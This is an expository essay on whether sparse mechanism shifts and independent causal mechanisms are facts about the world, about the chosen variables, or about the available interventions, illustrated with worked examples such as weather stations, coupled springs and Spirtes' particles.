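# Whether sparsity and independent mechanisms belong to the world or to the description

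## Mechanisms, sparse changes and three answers to the question

Causal modelling is the study of what affects what in a system, and of what would happen if someone changed part of it. It has roots in statistics, economics and philosophy. In machine learning, a subfield called causal representation learning looks for suitable causal variables in raw data such as the pixels of an image. Models in all these fields usually assume that each variable depends directly on only a few others, that the rules producing the variables are separate from one another, and that only a few of these rules change when circumstances do. These assumptions can settle the direction of cause and effect when the data alone cannot. It is much less clear where this structure comes from. It may be a fact about the world, a result of the variables chosen to describe the world, or something that holds only between a system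 and the things one can do to it.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of weather stations, with a station's altitude and its average annual temperature as the variables. A causal graph has a node for every variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and the arrows may not form a cycle. The graph for this example has one arrow, from altitude to temperature. A cause is direct only relative to the variables in the graph, so adding a variable between these two would replace the arrow with a path through the new variable.

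The mechanism of a variable is the rule by which its direct causes determine it. One can write it as a function, $X_i = f_i(\mathbf{PA}_i, U_i)$, where $\mathbf{PA}_i$ stands for the direct causes (the "parents") of $X_i$ and $U_i$ for noise, meaning whatever the model leaves unexplained. Or one can write it as a conditional distribution, $P(X_i \mid \mathbf{PA}_i)$, which for the stations is the spread of temperatures to expect at each altitude. If the noise terms are independent of one another, multiplying the conditional distributions gives back the probability of every combination of values:

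$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=P(X_1\mid \mathbf{PA}_1)\times P(X_2\mid \mathbf{PA}_2)\times\cdots\times P(X_n\mid \mathbf{PA}_n)$$

This product is the causal factorization, but the same joint distribution can be factored in any order. For instance, multiplying the distribution of temperatures by the distribution of altitudes at each temperature gives the same result. Schölkopf and colleagues call factorizations like this one entangled.

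An intervention changes one variable or its mechanism from outside and leaves the other mechanisms as they were. A hard intervention fixes the variable at some value and cuts it off from its causes. A soft intervention only alters the variable's mechanism. In the genetic setting of *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026), knocking out a gene is a hard intervention and partly suppressing it is a soft one. The DAGs in the title are directed acyclic graphs, the loop-free kind just described.

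An environment is a setting, such as Austria or Switzerland, with its own data distribution over the same variables. A latent variable is one that nobody observed and the modeler has to infer. If it affects two observed variables, it is a confounder and can make them move together even though neither affects the other. The latent variables or the causal graph are identifiable if the data and the assumptions together determine them, up to stated ambiguities such as relabelling. With two variables, a single environment and no further assumptions, the causal graph is not identifiable, because an arrow from temperature to altitude can produce any joint distribution that an arrow from altitude to temperature can.

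### The principle and the hypothesis

The independent mechanisms principle, as Schölkopf and colleagues state it, is that the process generating a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". They divide this into two claims, that changing one mechanism does not change the others (influence) and that knowing some mechanisms gives no information about the rest (information). Defining "no information" precisely takes some mathematics.

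The independence is between the distribution of altitudes in a country and the physics by which height cools the air. Austria and Switzerland can therefore differ a good deal in their distributions of altitude while sharing nearly the same physics. The variables themselves, altitude and temperature, still depend heavily on each other.

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis concerns changes between environments. Schölkopf and colleagues propose that small changes in a distribution "tend to manifest themselves in a sparse or local way" in the causal factorization, meaning that they should usually not affect all the factors at once. In an entangled factorization, a change to one physical mechanism will disturb many or all of the terms. Schölkopf had already stated both this hypothesis and the principle of independent mechanisms in nearly the same words in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019).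 He traces the older idea, independent mechanisms, to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who assumed in 1944 that changing one equation of a system leaves the others unchanged, and to Herbert Simon's criterion that the true causal order is the one that stays invariant under the right sort of intervention.

Schölkopf and colleagues introduce the sparsity hypothesis as a consequence of the independence principle, but later present it only as consistent with the principle. The weaker wording seems right, because independent mechanisms need not change sparsely. Suppose a system has ten mechanisms, and each changes with probability 0.9 when the environment changes, independently of the rest. No mechanism informs or influences another, yet on average nine of the ten change. Sparsity requires the further assumption that the probability of change is small, which recent work adds separately. *Discrete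 Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which applies causal models to social surveys, gives every mechanism its own probability of shifting in a new domain and sets a prior that makes the expected probability small. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) includes independence and sparsity as two separate requirements in one assumption.

### A two-variable example

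Let $X$ and $Y$ be binary variables, where $X$ causes $Y$. $Y$ equals 1 with probability 0.9 when $X=1$ and with probability 0.2 when $X=0$. In the first environment, $X=1$ with probability 0.5. In the second, that probability has been raised to 0.8, while the mechanism of $Y$ stays the same.

| Factorization | Quantity | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | $P(X=1)$ | 0.50 | 0.80 |
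| Causal | $P(Y=1\mid X=1)$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Causal | $P(Y=1\mid X=0)$ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reverse | $P(Y=1)$ | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Reverse | $P(X=1\mid Y=1)$ | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Reverse | $P(X=1\mid Y=0)$ | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The change raises $P(Y=1)$ from $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.2=0.55$ to $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.2=0.76$. By Bayes' rule, $P(X=1\mid Y=1)$ goes from $0.45/0.55$ to $0.72/0.76$. Only one of the two factors in the causal factorization has changed, $P(X)$, while both factors in the reverse factorization, $P(Y)$ and $P(X\mid Y)$, have changed.

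The result does not depend on these particular numbers. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) proves that a change in $P(X)$ alone always changes both $P(Y)$ and $P(X\mid Y)$, provided that $X$ and $Y$ have equally many values, that every combination occurs, and that the table of joint probabilities has full rank. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) also covers the case where the mechanism of $Y$ changes and $P(X)$ does not. For that case it assumes faithfulness, which rules out exact cancellations. Without this assumption the result can fail. If 0.9 changes to 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.3 in the first environment, $P(Y=1)$ is still exactly 0.55, so only one factor of the reverse factorization changes, and counting changes no longer distinguishes the two directions. Such cancellations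 are assumed away because they require a coincidence.

Perry and colleagues conclude that if a researcher has data from both environments and assumes that only one mechanism changed, the direction of the arrow is identifiable, because $X\to Y$ accounts for the data with one change and $Y\to X$ needs two. Sparsity is a premise of this inference, so a graph recovered this way is not evidence that shifts are sparse. A researcher who assumed otherwise would have had no reason to prefer that graph.

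### Few arrows and few changes

So far, "sparse" has referred to two different things. Interactions are sparse when each variable in the graph depends directly on only a few others. A mechanism shift is sparse when only a few mechanisms differ between environments. Goyal and Bengio (2020) want learning systems to assume both, and in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* they call them "different but related", but the difference tends to get lost.

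Sparsity in the graph and sparsity in what changes between environments do not imply each other. Perry and colleagues give an example with three variables and an arrow between every pair, where the graph is as dense as possible but the environments can still differ in a single mechanism. The reverse could happen in a supply chain of twenty firms, each buying from just one other, observed before and after a war. The graph is about as sparse as a connected graph can be, but the war may well have changed how every firm turns its supplies into output.

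Changing one mechanism can change many variables downstream. In the linear model of *Causal Network Discovery*, each gene's activity is a weighted sum of the activities of its regulators, plus noise. An experiment alters the mechanism of one gene, but the average activity of many others may then change because the effect travels along the arrows. The same would happen in the supply chain if only the first firm had been hit. Somebody who only compares averages before and after will see a dense change even when the change is sparse in the hypothesis's sense, with only one altered mechanism, so one needs to know the graph first to count changed mechanisms.

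Hidden variables can also distort the count. *Identifying Structural Biases* distinguishes shifts in the mechanisms themselves from the shifts an observer finds when latent confounders and sample selection affect the data. When a confounder's own mechanism changes, the conditional distributions of several observed variables may change together, so the paper treats variables that repeatedly shift in the same comparisons as the main candidates for such confounding.

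Researchers also disagree on how few mechanisms must change for a shift to count as sparse. Perry and colleagues require only that at least one mechanism changes and at least one does not, so a shift that changes 99 out of 100 would qualify. *Identifying Structural Biases* requires that any given variable's mechanism differ between two contexts with probability below one half. Whether shifts count as sparse also depends on which environments one compares. Suppose there are three mechanisms and three environments, and each environment departs from a common baseline in a different mechanism. Any two of the environments share one mechanism, but no mechanism is the same in all three. One can check the claim that natural shifts are sparse only after fixing the variables, the threshold and the environments to compare.

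### Three positions

On the realist position, sparsity and independence are facts about the world, and good models capture them. Schölkopf and colleagues come close to this position when they "view any real-world distribution as a product of causal mechanisms", although they also want a causal model to specify which interventions are possible, and they let the right level of detail depend on the task. Goyal and Bengio expect sparse shifts because an action happens at a particular place and time, so it can directly affect only very few high-level variables, and any other changes follow from those effects. It would support the realist position if shifts were sparse in variables that somebody had chosen beforehand for other purposes, across environments that nobody had arranged. A physical law that implied the sparsity would be stronger evidence. Shifts that stayed dense under every reasonable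 choice of variables would be evidence against the position.

The descriptive position locates the sparsity in the variables the modeler chose, and Goyal and Bengio offer some support for this view too. They observe that "If I drop the ball, it will fall" predicts a good deal from very few variables, whereas it is very hard to predict one pixel of an image from three others. They add that when people cannot explain a change in the words they have, they coin a new one, which stands for a latent variable that makes the change simple. Peter Spirtes showed that two different sets of variables can describe one causal system equally well, which suggests that there is no "correct" set. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends this result to linear structural equation models in general. Two kinds of evidence would support the descriptive position. One is pairs of descriptions,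 one sparse and one dense, that agree in all their predictions, including those about interventions, and where only convenience favours the sparse one. The other is a record of modelers redefining their variables until the shifts came out small. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, grants that causal conclusions depend on the variables, but assumes that some choices are better than others and defends criteria for making them. If criteria that don't mention sparsity kept selecting the sparse description, a defender of the descriptive position would have to explain why.

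On the relational position, sparsity and independence hold between a system and a set of actions or perturbations on it. Janzing and Garrido Mejia begin with a set of elementary actions and draw the causal arrows so that each action changes the mechanism of only one variable, which makes the independent mechanisms principle part of the definition of causal structure. In one example, a child places a ball on a sloping track and a sensor measures its speed further on. An older child starts the ball higher up, which changes the distribution of starting positions. Moving the sensor changes how speed depends on position. Each of these changes takes one action, but changing the distribution of speeds without changing how position depends on speed would take both, carefully matched. The actions need not be human if one follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*,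 which treats an intervention as a suitable causal process from outside with "no essential connection with human action". A system that had different sparse causal structures under different sets of actions, with the variables held fixed, would support the position. If the structure were the same whatever the actions, mentioning them would add little. On Dong's account in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, the need for well-defined interventions also bears on which variables can serve as causes, which ties the actions back to the description.

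Evidence of any of these kinds depends on someone deciding which events count as changes to which mechanisms, and a bad choice can make every experiment worthless. Suppose a modeler believes that $Y$ causes $X$ in the example above, and then sees that both of her factors have changed in the data from the second environment. She can keep her arrow by replying that whoever produced that environment must have intervened on both variables. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, prove that this reply is always available to someone who uses the model's own notion of intervention to decide which actions count as interventions. No experiment can then refute a model that fits the undisturbed data. They also develop five interpretations that avoid this circularity, all of which restrict which actions may count as which interventions. A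 realist who reports that only one mechanism changed must therefore say what would have counted as two changing, and a defender of the relational position must name the elementary actions before seeing which arrows they produce.

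## What it means for mechanisms to be independent

As the weather station example showed, $P(X)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ can be independent while $X$ and $Y$ depend heavily on each other. Within a single environment, the mechanisms' independence also cannot be statistical. Two variables are statistically independent if $P(X,Y)=P(X)P(Y)$, so that learning the value of one gives no information about the other. But the mechanisms in the first environment of the two-variable example are three fixed numbers, 0.5 for $P(X)$ and 0.9 and 0.2 for $P(Y\mid X)$. These numbers are not repeated random draws, so they have no joint distribution that could factorize.

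*Group invariance principles for causal generative models* (Besserve, Shajarisales and colleagues, 2017) calls this a conceptual difficulty, because the principle compares an input with a mechanism and ordinary statistical independence does not cover that comparison. Researchers have proposed several replacements, and the four below all require the modeler to supply something the data do not contain.

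### Changing one mechanism alone

Mechanisms are independent in this sense if, for every variable $X_i$, some intervention replaces $P(X_i\mid \mathbf{PA}_i)$ with a different distribution and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (Marx and Vreeken, 2021) illustrates this with the altitude and temperature of cities. If someone lifted a city into the air, its new temperature would follow from the same physics as before. If every household turned on the heating, the temperature would rise but the altitude would not change.

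The modeler supplies the variables and a list of possible changes. Whether the mechanisms count as independent depends mostly on that list, because on paper one can change any factor of any factorization alone. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) notes that every choice of conditional distributions for a graph gives a joint distribution that fits the graph. For example, one can write down a new distribution of city temperatures, keep the old distribution of altitudes at each temperature, and get a valid joint distribution. The objection is that no ordinary action on cities would have that result, and somebody has to decide which actions are ordinary.

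The definition of an intervention does not settle whether independence belongs to the world or to the description, because it assumes that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. Little arbitrariness remains when researchers agree on the manipulations, as with gene knockouts, but a lot remains for a variable like national income, which can be raised in many ways with different side effects. Some authors accept this dependence on the choice of manipulation and define causal structure by the available actions.

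### Sharing no algorithmic information

Janzing and Schölkopf make "no information" precise with Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity $K(s)$ of a string $s$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $s$ and then stops, on a fixed universal Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program). A million zeros have low complexity. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. The information that two strings share is the number of bits saved by compressing them together:

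$$I(x:y)\stackrel{+}{=}K(x)+K(y)-K(x,y)$$

The plus sign means that the two sides may differ by a constant that does not depend on the strings. Two strings can be identical and still share very little information. Suppose two people each write down the same 1,000 binary digits of $\pi$. A short program prints these digits, so the match could be a coincidence and does not show that the two people communicated.

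A causal graph satisfies the algorithmic version of the principle if the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of separate shortest descriptions of the mechanisms:

$$K(P(X_1,\dots,X_n))\stackrel{+}{=}\sum_i K(P(X_i\mid \mathbf{PA}_i))$$

With two variables, this means $I(P(X):P(Y\mid X))\stackrel{+}{=}0$. Janzing and Schölkopf picture $P(X)$ as a source that emits values and $P(Y\mid X)$ as a machine that processes them. If the designs of the source and the machine share information, something besides the emitted values must connect them, such as an engineer who worked on both.

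In their main example, $X$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and $Y$ equals $\mu+\lambda X$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. $P(X)$ takes almost nothing to describe, and $P(Y\mid X)$ takes the three numbers $\mu$, $\lambda$ and $\sigma$. The two share nothing. In the reverse factorization, $P(Y)$ is a mixture of two Gaussians and again takes all three numbers, while the other factor is an S-shaped curve:

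$$P(X=1\mid y)=\frac12\left(1+\tanh\frac{\lambda(y-\mu)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The curve's midpoint is $\mu$ and its steepness depends on $\lambda/\sigma^2$, so anyone who knows $P(Y)$ can work out the curve. The factors share $K(\mu)+K(\lambda/\sigma^2)$ bits, and Janzing and Schölkopf reject $Y\to X$ for that reason, without considering the alternative. Moving the curve sideways or changing its steepness without adjusting $P(Y)$ to match would produce a joint distribution that is no longer a mixture of two Gaussians and takes two more numbers to describe.

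The asymmetry can vanish. Marx and Vreeken mention that both directions have the same form if the cause is Gaussian and the effect is a linear function of it plus Gaussian noise. The asymmetry is also bounded. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the total complexity of one factorization is at most twice that of the other, up to a constant.

The modeler again chooses the variables, and now also the universal machine. Changing machines can alter any complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it could easily exceed the complexity of the numbers 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, so the definition gives no usable answer in the two-variable example. Janzing and Schölkopf concede that for fixed real objects the threshold for "dependent" depends heavily on the context.

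Besides choosing the machine, one has to choose how accurately to describe distributions, because a probability can be an uncomputable number with infinite complexity. One also has to choose what to take as background. The genomes of two unrelated people share a great deal of information because both are human, but most of this shared information disappears once a description of the human genome is given. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore call causality "a relative concept". Because no program can compute $K$ for every string, working methods search a limited class of models instead of all programs, an approach called minimum description length. The choice of that class leaves far more room for discretion than the choice of machine.

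### Varying independently across environments

With many environments, the mechanisms can be random variables. Each environment has its own $P(X)$ and its own $P(Y\mid X)$, and the mechanisms are independent in the ordinary statistical sense if these two vary independently from one environment to the next.

The mathematics starts from exchangeability, where the order of the observations makes no difference to their joint probability. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, explain it with two urns that hold black and white balls in different proportions. Someone picks an urn by a hidden coin toss and then keeps drawing from it, putting each ball back. Black then white is as probable as white then black. But the draws are not independent, since each black ball drawn makes it more likely that the urn is the one with the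 higher proportion of black balls. De Finetti's theorem of 1931 states that every infinite exchangeable sequence has this form, in which the draws are independent given a hidden parameter.

Guo and colleagues extended the theorem to causes in 2024. Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, restate it for an infinite exchangeable sequence of binary pairs $(x^i,y^i)$. Suppose that, given the first $n$ values of $X$, the first $n$ values of $Y$ never help to predict the next $X$. This holds if and only if there are statistically independent parameters $\theta$ and $\psi$ such that

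$$P(x^1,y^1,\dots,x^n,y^n)=\left[\int p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x^i\mid\theta)\,d\theta\right]\times\left[\int p(\psi)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y^i\mid x^i,\psi)\,d\psi\right]$$

Here $\theta$ fixes the mechanism of the cause and $\psi$ that of the effect.

The two environments of the earlier example show how this reveals a direction. Suppose they are equally likely, and a researcher takes two observations from one of them without knowing which. Once the first $X$ is known, the first $Y$ doesn't help predict the second $X$, as the theorem requires for $X\to Y$. The corresponding condition for $Y\to X$ fails, because the first $X$ helps predict the second $Y$ even when the first $Y$ is known. If the first $Y$ is 1, the second $Y$ is 1 with probability 0.68 when the first $X$ was 1, and 0.61 when it was 0. This happens because $P(Y)$ and $P(X\mid Y)$ change together between these environments, so the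 first $X$ carries information about which environment the data came from.

In this example only $P(X)$ varies. Reizinger and colleagues prove that variation in either $P(X)$ or $P(Y\mid X)$ alone is enough, provided there are no exact cancellations. If neither varies, the method cannot work.

The modeler chooses the environments, and that choice can make mechanisms vary independently or together. Suppose a researcher studying altitude and temperature picks mountainous countries near the equator and flat ones in the far north. The distribution of altitudes and the expected temperature at each altitude now vary together, though the physics is the same. With a different selection of countries, they might vary independently. Two mechanisms may also vary together in the data because whoever changes them always changes both, even if they could change each one separately.

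It also matters what the distribution over $\theta$ describes. Brogueira and Figueiredo stress that the urn draws are dependent only for an observer who doesn't know which urn it is. The independence of $p(\theta)$ and $p(\psi)$ is a fact about an actual population of environments if they are frequencies in that population, but a fact about the modeler if they express the modeler's uncertainty.

### Generic position

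Besserve and colleagues start from a picture in which a red triangle seems to partly cover a yellow square. The visible edges lie on seven straight lines, three for the triangle and four for the square. If the square is behind the triangle, rotating it still leaves seven lines. The picture could also show an oddly shaped yellow object in front of a red one, with edges that happen to line up. Rotating that object would break the alignment and give at least nine lines. The first reading is more plausible because the second needs a coincidence.

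The general definition has a cause $x$, a mechanism $m$, a group $\mathcal G$ of transformations and a contrast $C$, which is a number computed from the effect. (A group here is a set of reversible transformations that one can combine, such as all rotations.) The pair is generic if the contrast is close to its average over random transformations of the cause:

$$C(mx)\approx \mathbb E_{g}\,C(mgx)$$

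The trace method, an earlier technique, is a special case. The cause is a list of $n$ numbers with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the mechanism is a matrix $M$, the group consists of the rotations, and $\tau$ is the average of a matrix's diagonal entries. Genericity then requires $\tau(M\Sigma M^T)\approx\tau(\Sigma)\,\tau(MM^T)$.

Suppose the cause has two components, and $M$ triples the first and leaves the second unchanged. The variance of the cause is 4 along one axis and 1 along the perpendicular axis. If the wide axis lies at 45 degrees to the direction that $M$ stretches, both sides of the condition equal 12.5, so the condition holds. If the wide axis lies exactly along the stretched direction, the left side is 18.5 and the right side is still 12.5, so cause and mechanism look tuned to each other. If we treat the effect as the cause in the 45-degree case, with $M^{-1}$ as the mechanism,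 the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 6.9, so the condition fails in the reverse direction.

The modeler has to choose the group, the contrast and the feature of the cause to transform (here the covariance matrix). Rotations mix the components, so the answer depends on their units. In the 45-degree case, recording the first component of the cause in units ten times smaller leaves the left side at 12.5 and raises the right side to 68.8. The relation now looks finely tuned, although only the units have changed. The choice of group therefore needs a justification, for example that the components are all the same kind of quantity and nothing favours any direction among them.

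Of these choices, only the universal machine has a theorem limiting how much it can matter, and that limit is of little use for short descriptions. The list of changes, the set of environments and the group each specify what else could have happened. Mechanisms can be independent relative to one range of alternatives and dependent relative to another, which fits the relational position better than the realist one. A realist can reply that nature fixes the right range, and the best case for that reply comes from physics.

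### Initial states and dynamical laws

Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law*, postulate that if someone or something prepares a system's initial state $s$ without any knowledge of the mechanism acting on it, the two share no algorithmic information. For a closed system whose law $D$ maps distinct states to distinct states, it follows that complexity cannot decrease, up to a constant. Independence means that knowing $D$ doesn't help to describe $s$. But anyone who knows $D$ can compute $s$ from $D(s)$ and back, so given $D$ the two states are equally complex. Hence, writing $D^*$ for the shortest description of $D$,

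$$K(s)\stackrel{+}{=}K(s\mid D^*)\stackrel{+}{=}K(D(s)\mid D^*)\stackrel{+}{\le}K(D(s))$$

If a gas starts in one corner of a grid, its initial state has a short description, the size of the occupied block. The law that moves the particles can then spread them into a pattern that needs a long description. For the reverse to happen, the scattered particles would have to start in exactly the positions from which this law collects them into the corner, so the initial state would contain information about the law.

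Janzing and colleagues get a causal direction from the same idea. Particles fly towards an uneven wall, crossing a line at position $x$ on the way in and at position $y=f(x)$ on the way out. The incoming positions carry no information about the wall. The outgoing ones do, because they bunch up wherever $f$ is flat. For an increasing $f$ that maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself, the method called information-geometric causal inference infers $X\to Y$ if

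$$\int_0^1 \log f'(x)\,p(x)\,dx<0$$

With uniform $p(x)$ and $f(x)=x^2$, the integral is about $-0.31$, and exchanging $x$ and $y$ makes it $+0.31$. A cruder test based on the assumption that entropy rises would get the direction of time backwards here, because the outgoing positions are less uniform than the incoming ones and so have lower Shannon entropy.

The asymmetry comes entirely from assuming independence at the start and not at the end. The law can be run backwards, and if the same postulate is applied to the final state and the inverse law, the same proof shows that complexity cannot increase towards the future. Independence at the start is plausible for the particles because whatever released them had no contact with the wall. This is a fact about the world, specifically about how the system came about, and the assumption would be false for an apparatus whose builder aimed the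 particles with the wall in mind. Janzing and colleagues also admit that $K$'s dependence on the machine could spoil its use in physics, and they hope for a version based on realistic particle interactions.

### Cause-effect pairs with a known direction

If nature tends to choose causes and mechanisms independently, real data should carry traces of the causal direction. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, collected 100 pairs of variables from 37 data sets in fields such as meteorology, biology and economics, with directions they justified from background knowledge. Altitude and temperature is one pair. Each method sees only the two columns of numbers and has to name the cause. The tests used the 95 pairs in which both variables are single numbers, and pairs from the same data set shared a total weight of one, because they are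 often near-copies. (Four of the pairs relate the age of abalones to different measures of their weight.)

One family of methods assumes additive noise. It fits $Y=f(X)+N$ and checks whether the leftover $N$ is independent of $X$, then repeats this with $X$ and $Y$ swapped and picks the direction in which the leftover noise is closer to independent of the input. Janzing and colleagues connect this to algorithmic independence for linear $f$. When such a model holds from $X$ to $Y$, an equation relates $P(Y)$ to $P(X\mid Y)$, so these reverse factors share information.

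The original additive-noise method was right on $63\pm10\%$ of the weighted pairs, where guessing gives 50%, and a variant reached $69\pm10\%$. Neither result is significant after correcting for the 37 methods tried. Mooij and colleagues estimated that an accuracy of 65% would need about 120 independent pairs to be significant, and by their weighting the collection amounted to 37. The information-geometric methods did worse than earlier reports had suggested. They compare the data with a uniform or Gaussian reference distribution, and on simulated data this choice affected accuracy more than the estimation method did. With the Gaussian reference, accuracy ranged from below chance to above 90% depending on the simulation. With the uniform reference, adding noise a billionth the size of the data's spread to the real pairs reduced two of the original information-geometric methods to chance accuracy.

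More than a decade later, the numbers are somewhat higher and hard to compare. The collection has grown to 108 pairs, and Brogueira and Figueiredo still describe it as the only widely accepted one of its kind. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) reports 66.3% and 54.1% for two variants of one method on 98 pairs. *FoundCause* (2026) reports 76.5% for its own neural network, trained for causal discovery, when all 102 pairs count equally and 68.4% with the weights. *Causal Discovery via Quantile Partial Effect* (2025) leaves out nine pairs with discrete values and tunes the settings of the methods it compares.

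Stienstra (2026), in *One Ruler*, reran several methods without tuning and required each to decide every pair. Weighted accuracies mostly fell between 66% and 77%. One method with a published score of 82.4% got 77.2%, a gap Stienstra attributes to pairs on which it had abstained. These results deserve some caution because the source is a single-author working paper that promotes its own method, and an AI agent carried out the experiments and analysis. The paper also reports 70.7% for a method that scores 63.7% in *FoundCause*.

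These results make it likely that the joint distributions of these pairs contain some clue to the direction, but that clue need not be the independence of mechanisms. Mooij and colleagues found that the ratio of a variable's range to its standard deviation was already informative about direction in the real pairs, though not in simulated ones, and they call the success of some information-geometric methods "somewhat of a mystery". According to *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026), the collection has more discrete causes than discrete effects, which a method could exploit without detecting anything about mechanisms. Stienstra's own method sorts one variable by the other and measures how well the result compresses. If it measured causal asymmetry, it should have scored about 50% on noise-free reversible relations, but it scored 27.6%, which Stienstra attributes to rounding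 in the data.

Even if a method did detect independent mechanisms, it would not show whether the independence belongs to the world or to the description. The collectors needed pairs of variables whose causal direction people already knew, so they used variables like altitude, age and horsepower, which people had singled out long before. Someone who holds the descriptive position would expect mechanisms to be independent in just those variables. Distinguishing the two positions would require running the same test on variables that nobody had picked for being easy to reason about, but those usually have no agreed causal direction to score against.

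## How a change of variables creates or destroys sparsity

Two unit masses slide without friction along a line between two walls. A spring of stiffness 1 ties each mass to the wall on its side, and a spring of stiffness 0.5 ties the masses to each other. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the displacements of the masses from rest, and let two dots stand for acceleration. Then

$$\ddot x_1=-1.5\,x_1+0.5\,x_2,\qquad \ddot x_2=0.5\,x_1-1.5\,x_2$$

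The 1.5 is the stiffness of a wall spring plus that of the coupling spring, since both pull a displaced mass back. Collecting the coefficients with their signs reversed gives the stiffness matrix:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Each equation gives a mass's acceleration from the current positions, so it can serve as the mechanism of that mass's variable. The off-diagonal entries of $-0.5$ mean that each mass acts on the other.

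Now describe the same masses by the sum $s=x_1+x_2$ and the difference $d=x_1-x_2$. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

$$\ddot s=-s,\qquad \ddot d=-2d$$

The stiffness matrix is now diagonal, with entries 1 and 2, so neither variable acts on the other. Physicists call $s$ and $d$ normal modes. When only $s$ varies, the masses swing together and the coupling spring keeps its length. When only $d$ varies, they swing in opposite directions. Since $s$ and $d$ determine the positions, the two descriptions make the same predictions, but only the one in terms of positions contains interactions.

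Suppose the first wall spring stiffens by 0.2. In positions, only the equation for $x_1$ changes, where 1.5 becomes 1.7. In modes, both equations change, and the modes begin to act on each other:

$$\ddot s=-1.1\,s-0.1\,d,\qquad \ddot d=-0.1\,s-2.1\,d$$

If the coupling spring stiffens by 0.2 instead, both position equations change, with 1.5 becoming 1.7 and 0.5 becoming 0.7. Only one of the mode equations changes, the one for $d$, whose coefficient rises from 2 to 2.4. The variables that make the dynamics sparsest therefore need not make the changes sparsest. The modes never interact in the original system, but positions are the better choice for someone who expects the wall springs to wear out one at a time.

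Other choices include the sum together with the position of the second mass. The table gives the number of equations that change when one spring stiffens by 0.2.

| Spring that stiffens | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $s$ and $d$ | $s$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wall spring | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second wall spring | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Coupling spring | 2 | 1 | 1 |

No column has a 1 in every row, but adding variables can produce such a column. Suppose the modeler keeps the positions and also treats the force of each spring as a variable. The accelerations now depend on the forces, and each force depends on how far its spring is stretched. Stiffening any one spring then changes only one mechanism, the rule for that spring's force. A realist will say these variables work because there really are three springs, and someone could replace any of them without touching the others. That is a good reply here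 because we know what the system is made of, but a modeler who saw only the masses move would have to infer the springs.

### Grue and the two particles

The philosophical form of the problem goes back to Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction and Forecast* (1955). An object is "grue" if someone examines it before some chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" disagree about emeralds first examined after that date. The date in its definition does not set "grue" apart from "green", because a person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (the same definition with the two colours exchanged) would need the date to define "green".

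Modes and positions each look similarly contrived to someone who starts from the other. Someone who starts from the modes, for example, has to write a position as $x_1=(s+d)/2$. The analogy is imperfect because the green and grue hypotheses make different predictions, while descriptions in positions and modes make the same ones. The two descriptions differ in which changes count as changes to one thing.

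Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, gives an example with two particles that stay wherever someone puts them. Their positions $P_1$ and $P_2$ are independent, each with variance 1. He redescribes them as

$$C=2P_1+P_2,\qquad D=P_1+2P_2$$

If the particles are at 2 and 3, then $C=7$ and $D=8$. Moving only the first particle to 0 changes both new variables, $C$ to 3 and $D$ to 6. Changing one new variable also moves both particles. If $C=1$ and $D=3$, the particles are at $-1/3$ and $5/3$, and setting only $C$ to 0 moves them to $-1$ and 2.

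The redescription also creates a correlation of 0.8 between $C$ and $D$. Neither causes the other, and Spirtes argues that there is no hidden common cause, because the positions at a given moment are the same facts as $C$ and $D$ at that moment, described differently, and not their causes. This violates the usual assumption that causally unconnected variables are independent. The problem is worse if the original variables interact. Spirtes starts from one arrow, $A\to B$, with $B=3A$ plus an independent error, and forms $C=2A+B$ and $D=A+2B$. At equilibrium $C$ and $D$ depend on each other, so the arrow has become a cycle, and their errors are correlated. Spirtes knew of no algorithm that could reliably recover graphs with both cycles and correlated errors.

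Perhaps we can identify the right variables by whether we can intervene on them. Spirtes considers an argument of this kind for choosing the positions. The particles occupy separate regions of space, and changing $C$ without changing $D$ means moving both particles at once by matching amounts. According to the argument, no mechanism could do this reliably without a faster-than-light signal between them. This seems too strong, because two people who have agreed on a time could move the first particle by 2 and the second by $-1$, which raises $C$ by 3 and leaves $D$ unchanged. The argument does show that changing $C$ alone takes two coordinated moves.

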